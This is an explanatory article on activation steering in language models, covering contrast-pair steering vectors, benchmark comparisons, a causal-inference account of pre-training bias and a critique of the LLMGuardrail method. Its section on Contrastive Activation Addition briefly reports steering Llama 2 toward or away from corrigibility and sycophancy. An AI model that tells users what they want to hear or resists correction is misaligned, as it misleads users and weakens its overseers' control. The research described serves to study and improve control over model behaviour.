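# Steering language models toward desired attributes when pre-training has biased their representations

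## How language models are steered and where bias can enter

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one of the likely ones to the sequence and repeats. Its abilities come mainly from pre-training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts existing text well. Steering means shifting a model's output toward an attribute, such as truthfulness, politeness or a cheerful tone, at run time, without retraining. A user can do this by adding an instruction to the input (prompt steering), and someone with access to the model's internals can do it by editing activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output (activation steering).

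Both routes rely on what the model learned in pre-training, including unintended associations. If weddings mostly appear in happy contexts in the training text, the model's representation of a neutral sentence about weddings may already be shifted toward happiness. Steering an attribute can then also affect whatever the model learned to associate with it.

### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

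Most modern language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step processes each token's vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. A hidden state has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early work on steering.

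Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a running sum travels through the network from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, a term that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers communicate through it. According to *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers share this stream, an edit to it at layer 6 changes the input of every later layer.

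### Why concepts are treated as directions

The idea that one can add "more politeness" to a vector comes from older work on word embeddings, in which each word has a single fixed vector. As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount, researchers noticed in 2013 that the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man":

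$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{king}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{man}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{woman})$$

If this holds in general, gender corresponds to a direction in the vector space, and adding one fixed vector turns masculine words into feminine ones. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the hidden states of language models. In its strong version all features are directions, and in its weak version some are.

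The strong version of the linearity hypothesis is false, because some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Many examples support the weak version, but they do not generalize easily. GloVe, a set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one test of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that evidence of linearity for one feature in one model does not establish it for another feature or model, and they list steering among the techniques that assume linearity. Steering may still work despite these limits. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) say it needs only approximately linear structure at the place where someone intervenes.

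The usual way to check whether a hidden state carries a property is to train a probe, a small classifier, on hidden states with known labels. A linear probe learns a vector $w$ and estimates the probability of the property as $\sigma(h \cdot w)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy depends heavily on which property the probe is trained to detect. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white" stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it to produce its output.

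### A steering vector from one contrast pair

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, a method that needs only two prompts. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings". These form a contrast pair, which means they should differ only in the attribute being steered. "Love" and "hate" are the steering prompt. The rest, "I … talking about weddings", is the semantic prompt, which carries the subject matter.

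1. Run the model on both sentences and record the hidden states at a chosen layer $l$. If one sentence is shorter, pad it so that the positions line up.
2. Subtract the states of the negative sentence from those of the positive one. The result is the steering vector.
3. Run the model on the user's own prompt up to layer $l$, multiply the steering vector by a coefficient $c$, add it to the hidden states there, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

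$$h^l \leftarrow h^l + c\,(h^l_+ - h^l_-)$$

Turner and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a fictional model whose hidden states are single numbers. The user's prompt is "I love dogs", and at layer 6 the state for "I" is 20. The steering prompt is "wedding", whose state at that position is 36, the opposite prompt is empty, and the coefficient is 1. The method adds 36, so every later layer computes from 56 instead of 20.

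In the love–hate pair, the subtraction should remove everything the two states have in common, including weddings. The removal is exact only if the shared words contribute equally to both states, an assumption that Chu and colleagues dispute. The shared background also depends on the pair. For example, Turner and colleagues contrast "I talk about weddings constantly" with "I do not talk about weddings constantly", where weddings are the target.

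The method can strongly change what a model writes about. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it. But the method is also fragile. A vector made from "Love" alone did not make hostile completions friendly, while one made by subtracting "Hate" from "Love" did. On OPT, another open model, a love–hate vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

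### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from one pair contains every peculiarity of those two sentences. Contrastive Activation Addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, proposed, averages over hundreds of pairs so that the peculiarities cancel. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two answers, A and B. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. The positive version ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior in question, here corrigibility (acceptance of correction), and the negative version ends with the other letter. The researchers record the hidden state at the letter and average the differences:

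$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\, \in D} \big[\, a_l(p, c_p) - a_l(p, c_n) \,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $p$ the question text, $c_p$ and $c_n$ the two letters, and $a_l$ the hidden state at layer $l$. At run time the method adds $v$ at every token position after the user's prompt.

On Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering. It rose to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with the vector subtracted. Instructing the model to be corrigible in a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the user's text) gave 0.79, and combining the prompt with the vector gave 0.93. Adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 when it should have raised it. These scores come from 50 held-out questions per behavior in the same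 two-letter format as the training pairs, so they alone can't show whether the vector affects the behavior or just the response to that format. GPT-4's ratings of free-form answers also moved in the intended direction.

The general form of this construction is the difference of means. Let $H^+$ be the hidden states of positive examples and $H^-$ those of negative ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha w$$

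The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ steers away from the attribute. With matched pairs, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so Contrastive Activation Addition is a special case of this formula. The formula also works with unmatched examples, which many researchers use. In *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) drew positive examples from the concept's genre (text, code or mathematics) and negative examples from a fixed mixture of all three genres, 70% of it ordinary text. For a programming concept, the two averages therefore differ in genre as well as in the concept, and the steering vector contains some of both differences.

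### The first principal component

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, find the direction differently. They put each text into a template with a question about how much of a concept, such as honesty, the text contains, and record the hidden state at the last token before the model's answer would begin. They pair the states, subtract one from the other in each pair, and apply principal component analysis to the differences. The first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences spread out most, becomes the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough.

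No one has to label the texts as honest or dishonest, which avoids the annotators' prejudices. But the direction of greatest spread matches the attribute only if nothing else varies more. If the paired texts also differ in topic, the direction can reflect topic instead, and Zou and colleagues report better results when the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept. The analysis also doesn't show which way along the direction means more of the attribute, so a few labeled examples are needed to determine the sign.

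With a vector $v$ in hand, the simplest control is to add or subtract it. A second operation amplifies whatever the hidden state already contains: it adds $v$ if the state points toward $v$ and subtracts it if the state points away. A projection instead deletes the component along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Zou and colleagues point out that adding a reading vector applies the same push to every input, so a text that is already polite is pushed toward politeness as much as a rude one. To compute their alternative, the contrast vector, they run each new input through the model twice under opposite instructions and use the difference. This method steered much better in their tests, but it requires extra computation for every input.

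Steering success also depends on where the hidden states are taken from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the source of the steering vector, across three models and four families of tasks, and found that success changed substantially. The best vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce the behavior. The presence of the behavior in the source text did not by itself explain the success. Subtracting the prompts' shared meaning gave a cleaner and more stable vector.

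### Activation steering beside prompting and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the third common way to change a model's behavior, continues training on new examples, which changes the weights. Ostermann and colleagues recommend it for changes that should be permanent and apply everywhere. They see prompting as suited to quick, task-specific changes, and activation steering to local, temporary ones, since users can switch off a steering vector at any time.

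Prompting has mostly outperformed other steering methods. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on two small open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They scored each method on how well it detects a concept in text (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) and how well it steers (0 to 2). The steering score combines the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering toward it |
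|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning (trains small added matrices) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one vector for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as any other method in the table but steers worst (last column). So a direction that separates two classes of text may not change the model's output.

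Later work has narrowed the gap in places. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. This brought sparse autoencoders close to the level of LoRA on the same benchmark, where they had previously done poorly. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting is still the strongest method on AxBench, but the new steering method outperforms it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

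*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, evaluated 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety, truthfulness and social bias. No activation method expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere. On the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 points on a scale of 0 to 2, and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. The difference-of-means method raised the concept score by 0.31, and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the ranking may differ on larger ones.

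A side observation is more relevant to bias. At low strength, some vectors improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. The effect of a random disturbance would not depend on the vector's sign. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that the direction for one concept also contains parts of others.

### Three things called bias

The literature uses the word for at least three different problems, and a method can reduce one of them while leaving the others alone.

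Pre-training bias is an association that distorts steering. For example, a model may associate weddings with happiness. This association may be harmless and even accurate, but a happiness vector built from sentences about weddings can end up partly a vector for weddings, or can be too strong or too weak on other subjects.

Social bias is the unfair treatment of groups of people. Researchers often measure it with BBQ, a hand-built set of questions in which a model can fall back on a stereotype. For example, the model might name the older of two people as the forgetful one when the text doesn't indicate who is. Yang and colleagues count social bias among the side effects of steering because a vector for an unrelated concept can change it. Social bias and pre-training bias can overlap. If a model associates a nationality with rudeness, the association is unfair to people of that nationality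 and also distorts a politeness vector built from sentences about them.

Answer-format bias is a preference for the form of an answer, such as the letter A, regardless of its meaning. Panickssery and colleagues observed that the hidden states in their pairs always separate by letter, on top of any separation by behavior.

### Confounders and backdoor paths

Several proposed remedies draw on causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations. Suppose fires with more firefighters on the scene end in more damage, because larger fires bring out more crews and also destroy more. The size of the fire is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither causes the other.

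A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct cause as an arrow. In this one, an arrow runs from fire size to crews and another from fire size to damage. A third runs from crews to damage, and this is the effect the city wants to know. A backdoor path is any path between the supposed cause and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause:

$$\text{crews} \leftarrow \text{fire size} \rightarrow \text{damage}$$

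To estimate the effect of the crews, an analyst has to block this path, either by comparing only fires of the same size or by assigning crews at random, which stops fire size from influencing how many crews arrive. The analyst may well then find that additional crews reduce damage, the opposite of what appears in the raw records.

The same reasoning explains why researchers match their prompts. If the positive examples were all about weddings and the negative ones all about taxes, the subject would be a confounder, because it would vary with the choice between "love" and "hate" and also affect the output. The difference of means would then partly reflect the difference between weddings and taxes. A contrast pair keeps the subject fixed, just as the analyst keeps the size of the fire fixed. Chu and colleagues describe such a pair as an intended randomized controlled trial, with "love" as the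 treatment group, "hate" as the control group and the strength of the steering vector as the treatment effect. They grant that matching blocks the path from the semantic prompt to the steering prompt but argue that a second path stays open inside the model's representations.

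## The argument that matched prompts do not remove the bias

Chu and colleagues argue that the open path runs through the semantic prompt. If the model associates weddings with happiness, the words "I … talking about weddings" push its representation toward the positive end in both prompts. Chu and colleagues conclude that subtracting "hate" from "love" gives a biased steering vector even when the rest of the sentence is identical. But a push that is equal in both prompts cancels in the subtraction, so the conclusion needs a further premise.

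### Four representations and two graphs

Chu and colleagues divide every input into a steering prompt $S$ and a semantic prompt $C$. In the wedding sentence, the steering word sits inside the semantic prompt. In their experiments, $S$ is a prefix that encourages or discourages an attribute such as truthfulness, and the same $C$ follows it each time. They call the model's output $Y$ and define four representations between input and output:

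| Symbol | Name | Where it comes from | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_+$, $R_-$ | Direction representation | The steering prompt | Affects only the output's direction on the attribute, such as truthful or untruthful |
| $R^{cy}$ | Semantic context representation | The semantic prompt | Affects the content of the output but not its direction |
| $R^{cd}$ | Semantic direction representation | The semantic prompt | Affects the direction implicitly, through associations from pre-training |
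| $\Delta R$ | Steering representation | $R_+ - R_-$ | The steering vector, which should be independent of $R^{cd}$ |

The first graph shows the assumption behind earlier steering methods. The subject influences both the steering prompt ($C \rightarrow S$) and the output ($C \rightarrow Y$), which makes it a confounder. In this graph, matched pairs break the link from $C$ to $S$, so the direction representation depends only on the steering prompt.

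The second graph, which they call the real situation, adds an arrow from $R^{cd}$ to the direction representation, written here as $R_\pm$:

$$S \rightarrow R_{\pm} \leftarrow R^{cd} \leftarrow C, \qquad R_{\pm} \rightarrow Y \leftarrow R^{cy} \leftarrow C$$

Matching the prompts leaves this arrow in place, because it lies inside the model and not in the experimenter's choice of words.

An arrow in a causal graph shows that one variable influences another, but not whether the influences of $S$ and $R^{cd}$ add up or one changes the size of the other, and the argument depends on which is true. The four representations are also theoretical parts of a hidden state. A model computes one vector per token at each layer, and Chu and colleagues give no procedure for extracting $R^{cy}$ and $R^{cd}$ separately from it.

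Word order limits where the added arrow can apply, because models such as GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right. The hidden state at "love" is the same whether the sentence continues about weddings or taxes, so the subject can affect the difference between two hidden states only from the token where it first appears. If the steering prompt is a prefix, the bias can enter only at or after the tokens of the semantic prompt.

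### The probe result on neutral prompts

Chu and colleagues used a probe to sort the representations of neutral prompts into positive and negative. The prompts contained no steering words, yet the probe classified some as positive and others as negative, in proportions that differed between models. They attribute this to differences in pre-training data and treat it as proof that the semantic prompt affects the direction of the output.

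A classifier with two classes has to put every prompt into one of them, even one whose representation leans neither way. If the probe classified 70% of one model's neutral prompts as positive, the model might represent everyday subjects favorably, or its probe might just have a low threshold for "positive". Chu and colleagues don't describe how they trained the probe, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right. A probe also can't show that such a lean affects the model's output.

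Some subjects may well lean toward one end of an attribute, but it is harder to tell whether that lean ends up in the steering vector.

### When the lean cancels and when it does not

Suppose a hidden state is a single number on an axis from hate to love. The word "love" adds 1, the word "hate" subtracts 1, and weddings add 0.8.

| Case | Average positive state | Average negative state | Difference |
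|---|---|---|---|
| Subject with no association | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| Weddings add 0.8 | 1.80 | −0.20 | 2.00 |
| Weddings add 0.8, but no state can exceed 1.2 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 1.40 |
| No ceiling; weddings are the subject of 90% of positive and 10% of negative examples | 1.72 | −0.92 | 2.64 |

If weddings add the same amount to both states, the difference is 2, as it is for a subject with no association. The steering vector therefore contains none of the model's bias about weddings, however large the offset is.

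The ceiling shrinks the difference to 1.4. "Love" and "weddings" together would bring the state to 1.8, but it stops at 1.2, while the negative state is too far from the limit to be affected. Such a ceiling is plausible. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), points out that moving further along a feature's direction may stop changing the meaning beyond some maximum that depends on the model.

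The general rule follows from a small piece of algebra. For each subject $c$, let $m_c$ be the midpoint between the positive and the negative state and $d_c$ half the difference between them. With $s = +1$ for "love" and $s = -1$ for "hate", every state is exactly

$$h(s, c) = m_c + s\, d_c, \qquad h(+1, c) - h(-1, c) = 2\, d_c$$

This requires no assumption about how the network works, since two numbers always have a midpoint and a difference. Subtraction removes $m_c$, so a bias can remain in a matched pair only if $d_c$ changes with the subject, a dependence statisticians call an interaction. For weddings with the ceiling, $m_c$ is 0.5 and $d_c$ is 0.7, compared with 0 and 1 for a neutral subject.

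Counterintuitively, the positive association in this example makes the love vector weaker. If the axis also has a floor at −1.2, a subject with an equally strong negative association, such as taxes at −0.8, gives states of 0.2 and −1.2, and the difference is again 1.4. Mixing wedding pairs with tax pairs would balance the two associations, but the vector would still be too short.

On a single axis, the experimenter can compensate for a short vector with a larger coefficient. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so $d_c$ is itself a vector and can change direction as well as length. The difference between loving and hating weddings may contain something about romance or family that is absent from the difference between loving and hating taxes. If all the contrast pairs are about weddings, all of that component enters the steering vector and is added to every prompt. This would harm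 steering, and a larger coefficient would make the harm worse.

Unmatched data need no interaction at all. When 90% of the positive and 10% of the negative examples concern weddings, the difference is

$$2 + 0.8 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 2.64$$

The extra 0.64 comes from the weddings, not from the words "love" and "hate". Matched pairs prevent this, but many steering vectors come from unmatched collections, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* warns that implicit imbalances can remain even after researchers balance the data for topic, style and length. In one experiment, researchers deliberately added a topic imbalance to test whether they could remove it. If the ceiling and the imbalance occur together, the difference is 2.10, so a vector of nearly the correct length can contain both errors.

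The argument of Chu and colleagues therefore holds only if the examples are unmatched or the subject and steering prompt interact. Their prompts are matched, so the argument depends on an interaction, and the probe result is not evidence for or against one. A probe on prompts without steering words can at best detect that a subject leans one way. Finding an interaction would require combining the same two steering prompts with many subjects and checking whether the difference between the two varies across subjects.

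Such a test also has to specify its measurement scale. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), adding a steering vector shifts the log-odds of a concept (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative) by a constant amount. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. A shift of 2 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 88% only to 98%. The effect would look strong on one subject and weak on another if it were measured in probabilities, even if the two influences add exactly inside the model.

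### Confounder or effect modifier

The same distinction determines whether the semantic prompt is a confounder. Chu and colleagues use the usual definitions of confounder and backdoor path, and their comparison with a randomized trial treats the steering prompt as the supposed cause. An experimenter who writes both versions of every sentence chooses which steering prompt appears, regardless of the subject. No arrow points into $S$, so no backdoor path starts there. The arrow that Chu and colleagues add points into $R_\pm$, which comes after $S$. By their own definition, then, the subject does not confound the effect of the steering prompt.

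It may instead be an effect modifier, a variable that changes the size of an effect without causing the supposed cause. In the previous section's fire example, even if a city assigns crews at random, an additional crew may save a burning kitchen but achieve little against a fire that has spread across a whole block. The trial gives a correct average for the fires in it, but that average can mislead a city whose fires are larger. Similarly, matched wedding pairs give the correct difference for weddings, which may be the wrong one for taxes.

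"Confounder" does fit a different question. Suppose a researcher collects ordinary text and estimates how the direction representation affects the output by looking at which states and outputs occur together. The subject influences both, which opens a backdoor path:

$$R_{\pm} \leftarrow R^{cd} \leftarrow C \rightarrow R^{cy} \rightarrow Y$$

Activation steering sets the hidden state directly rather than estimating the effect in this way. This removes the arrow into $R_\pm$, just as assigning crews removes the arrow from fire size.

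The choice between "confounder" and "effect modifier" matters because the remedies differ. Researchers handle a confounder by matching or adjusting, which matched prompts already do. For an effect modifier, they need contrast pairs on the subjects that users will bring up, or a separate vector for each subject. Chu and colleagues instead try to remove the bias associated with the subject from the hidden states, using an adversarial training method called LLMGuardrail.

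### How much the effect of one vector varies

The most direct evidence on interaction comes from work on why steering fails. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behavior or attitude of an AI assistant (*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025). They computed each vector from 250 pairs at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions.

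They also varied how they built the pairs. A pair could end with the chosen answer, begin with an instruction for or against the behavior, include five example questions with answers, or combine these. The three elements allow seven combinations, since a pair with none of them would have nothing to contrast. The test questions had the same format throughout.

All seven prompt types moved the answers in the desired direction on average, and none was clearly best. But on about a third of the questions, steering made the desired answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six datasets that responded best, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the prompt type, and the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15. A shift of 2.12 multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 8. On the six worst datasets, the share was about half, and for some prompt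 types the average effect was negative.

Braun and colleagues measured these shifts as changes in the difference between the two answers' scores before the model converts them into probabilities. This difference is on a log-odds scale, so the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1 can't explain why the shifts vary, and it could not have reversed their sign anyway. The same vector has different effects on different questions, which is an interaction. But this interaction arises when the model processes a steered state, while Chu and colleagues' argument concerns the earlier stage, when researchers compute the vector.

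The vectors differed more than their average effects did. Braun and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Vectors for the same behavior from different prompt types had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. At the low end, two reasonable ways of writing the pairs led to almost unrelated directions, so at most a small part of each vector can be common to both, and the rest depends on how the researchers posed the contrast.

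### How well the pairs agree

Agreement between pairs is the useful measure at the stage where the vector is computed. If the question text only added an offset, every pair in a dataset would give the same difference, with a cosine similarity of 1 to the average. Braun and colleagues found far less agreement than this in pairs that differ in the final answer. Agreement was high in the datasets that responded best to steering, but in those that responded worst, the differences varied widely in direction, and some were at right angles to the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement also showed larger effects and had fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

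In the thesis, Braun compared the length of the individual differences with the length of the steering vector, which is their average. The ratio would be 1 if all differences were identical. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable ones, because differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel in the average. The differences' mean component along the steering vector equals the vector's own length, so a typical difference twice as long as the vector is at an angle of roughly 60 degrees to it (a cosine similarity of about 0.5), and one four times as long is at roughly 76 degrees. Even in the most steerable datasets, the part of a typical difference that is specific to its pair is about 1.7 times as large as the part it shares with the others.

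The lengths of the differences, by contrast, varied little within a dataset. The interaction in these data therefore mainly affects the direction of the differences, unlike the ceiling in the worked example, which affects only their length.

Part of the disagreement arises simply because the desired answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, so the contribution of the letter changes sign from pair to pair. Braun regards a model's preference for particular answer tokens as one case of a wider problem, in which individual pairs point in different directions and their average represents none of them well.

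Pairs that differ only in the instruction avoid this and most closely resemble the prefixes that Chu and colleagues use. They agreed far better. For most datasets, a vector from only 10 such pairs had a similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, while pairs that differed only in the answer needed about 150 to reach that level. If the pairs vary independently, the figure for 10 pairs corresponds to a similarity of roughly 0.7 or more for a single pair. Some interaction remains, but it is much smaller in the setting for which Chu and colleagues make their argument. The agreement may also make these vectors look more reliable than they are. All pairs in a dataset contain the same two instructions, so any peculiarity of their wording appears in every difference, and averaging does not remove it. The questions in each dataset also concern a single behavior, which makes them a narrower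 test than comparing weddings with taxes.

Braun and colleagues report that the separation of positive and negative states along the steering vector also predicts steering success. They measure it as the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. In poorly steerable datasets the two groups overlapped. But groups can overlap without any interaction. If weddings added 3 instead of 0.8 in the worked example, with no ceiling, hated weddings would be at 2 and loved taxes, which have no association, would be at 1. The groups would overlap even though every pair still differed by exactly 2. A large offset can therefore reduce the separation between groups without changing the steering vector.

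It isn't clear that disagreement between pairs causes steering to fail. Instruction pairs agreed with each other much more than answer pairs did, yet their vectors steered no better on average. Braun acknowledges that the multiple-choice test may have favored vectors built from answers. Braun also suggests that agreement and successful steering could both result from the model representing some behaviors, but not others, along one consistent direction. Datasets that were hard to steer with one prompt type were mostly hard to steer with the others too, which fits that explanation. These results all come from a single 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023.

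## LLMGuardrail: adversarial training for an unbiased steering vector

Chu and colleagues designed LLMGuardrail to remove the arrow that they added to the causal graph. The method trains a small addition to the model so that which way the semantic prompt leans can no longer be predicted from the hidden states, and then computes a difference of means from those states. They published it in October 2024 and tested it on models from 2023, so its scores are for an older generation of models. Two of its steps, the probe and the final projection, may not do what the causal argument requires.

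### Choosing layers and replacing their states

LLMGuardrail first selects the layers to work on. At every layer, Chu and colleagues train a linear probe to predict the attribute, such as truthfulness, from the hidden states. They keep the layers where the probe is most accurate on held-out examples, which tend to lie in the middle of the network. Probe accuracy is an indirect measure of how well a layer can be steered, because Wu and colleagues found that a direction can detect a concept well and still steer poorly.

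At each selected layer they insert a trainable block. It is a variant of LoRA, which normally adds the product of two small matrices to what a layer already computes. Here the product replaces the layer's state:

$$\hat r^{\,l} = B A\, r^{\,l-1}$$

The vector $r^{\,l-1}$ is a token's $d$-dimensional hidden state one layer below. The matrix $A$ compresses it to $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is much smaller than $d$, and $B$ expands the result back to $d$ dimensions.

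Replacing a state is far more drastic than adding to it. If $m$ were 16, each token's new state would depend on only 16 numbers. Taken literally, the formula also drops the residual stream's running sum and the attention step, so no information moves between tokens at that layer. The block therefore discards a lot of information before any attempt to remove bias, and training has to restore what the model needs.

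### Training the block against a probe

Part of the training is meant to hide the direction of the semantic prompt. A second probe, a small neural network, takes the new states at the semantic prompt's tokens and predicts a label, "desired" or "undesired". The block is trained to produce states on which this probe fails.

Gradient reversal makes it possible to train both at once. The gradient describes how the probe's error would change if each number in the hidden state rose slightly. If the gradient for one number is 0.3, ordinary training would lower that number, which helps the probe. A reversal layer between the state and the probe leaves the state unchanged on the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by $-\eta$ on the backward pass. With $\eta = 1$, the block receives −0.3 and training raises the number, which hurts the probe. The gradients for the probe's own weights aren't reversed,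 so the probe still learns to predict the label as well as it can. If it ends up at chance anyway, the block has learned to produce states from which the probe can't predict the label.

The formula that Chu and colleagues print departs from this scheme:

$$\mathcal{L}_{debias} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( y^{direction} - \mathrm{GradRev}\big(f(\hat r^{\,l}[-L_c:],\, \eta)\big) \Big)$$

Here $f$ is the probe, $y^{direction}$ is the label, and $[-L_c:]$ selects the last $L_c$ tokens, which make up the semantic prompt. The gradient reversal is applied to the probe's output, so it would also flip the gradient for the probe's own weights. Both parts would then learn to make the prediction worse, so the probe's failure would not be evidence that the information is gone. The formula also sums plain differences instead of using the expected classification loss, so positive and negative errors cancel. These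 may be notation errors, but Chu and colleagues also describe their goal as training the probe so that it cannot determine the bias, which matches the printed formula.

The rest of the training protects the model's abilities. A reconstruction loss compares the output of the model with the block to the output of the original model, using cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match a target. The total loss is

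$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pre} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{debias}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{pre}$ is the reconstruction loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the debias loss. After trying different values of $\alpha$, Chu and colleagues concluded that the reconstruction loss should carry more weight. The two losses conflict at the crucial point. The target of the reconstruction is the original model's own output, so wherever a subject's lean affects that output, the reconstruction loss rewards the block for keeping the lean.

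### How the probe can remove the wanted signal

The second probe reads tokens that come after the steering prefix. Because of attention, the states at those tokens contain some information about both the prefix and the subject. The labels determine which information the block removes, but Chu and colleagues define them only as the direction of the output.

Suppose the label simply follows the prefix, with "desired" for the positive prefix and "undesired" for the negative one. Every semantic prompt appears with both prefixes, so its own lean cannot help the probe guess the label. Only the trace of the prefix can. In the following example the prefix adds or subtracts 1, weddings add 0.8, and another subject has no association:

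| Prefix and subject | State before training | A state that defeats the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, weddings | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Negative, weddings | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Positive, neutral subject | 1.0 | 0 |
| Negative, neutral subject | −1.0 | 0 |

No probe can identify the prefix from the states in the last column. The steering vector is computed from the difference between the prefixes, which is now zero, so training would have removed the steering signal while leaving the wedding lean of 0.8 intact. The same holds for real hidden states with thousands of numbers, because if their distribution is the same under both prefixes, their averages are also the same, and the difference of means at those tokens is zero.

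Alternatively, the label may record whether the output was actually truthful or harmless. Both the prefix and the subject then help to predict the label, so the block has to remove both. Using a separate probe for each prefix would avoid this problem, because the steering prompt never varies within a prefix and only the subject could help to predict the label. Chu and colleagues don't describe doing this.

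In practice, some of the signal can remain, because the probe does not take the prefix's own tokens as input and the reconstruction loss requires the output to keep depending on the prefix. The block can satisfy both the probe and the loss by leaving the signal in the prefix tokens. Those tokens are a poor place to extract a steering vector from if *Where Steering Signals Come From* is right that the best vectors come from positions where the model is about to produce the behavior.

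### From debiased states to a vector and a score

After training, the method runs the model with the block on matched prompts and computes a difference of means $v$, averaging first over the $n$ tokens of each input and then over the $N$ inputs:

$$v = \frac{\bar d_1 + \dots + \bar d_N}{N}, \qquad \bar d_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\hat r^{+}_{kt} - \hat r^{-}_{kt}\big)$$

This gives one steering vector per selected layer. The average includes the prefix tokens, whose states differ partly because the two prefixes use different words.

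Chu and colleagues also use the same steering vector to explain outputs. For each generated token, they average the token's hidden states and the steering vector over the selected layers, then take the dot product of the two averages. A high value means the token aligns with the desired attribute. They shade the text by this value, flag the lowest-scoring tokens as signs of undesired content, and average the values over all tokens to score an entire answer.

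The alignment score can't be used to check the vector it is computed from. If the vector still contained a component for weddings, the token "wedding" would get a high score for happiness whether or not the sentence was happy, and a reader could not tell from the shading whether the score came from happiness or from weddings.

### The projection step

Many steering methods add a constant vector to every hidden state. LLMGuardrail instead amplifies what is already there. With $v$ for the steering vector and $\beta$ for the strength, each hidden state $r$ at a selected layer becomes

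$$r' = r + \beta\, \frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

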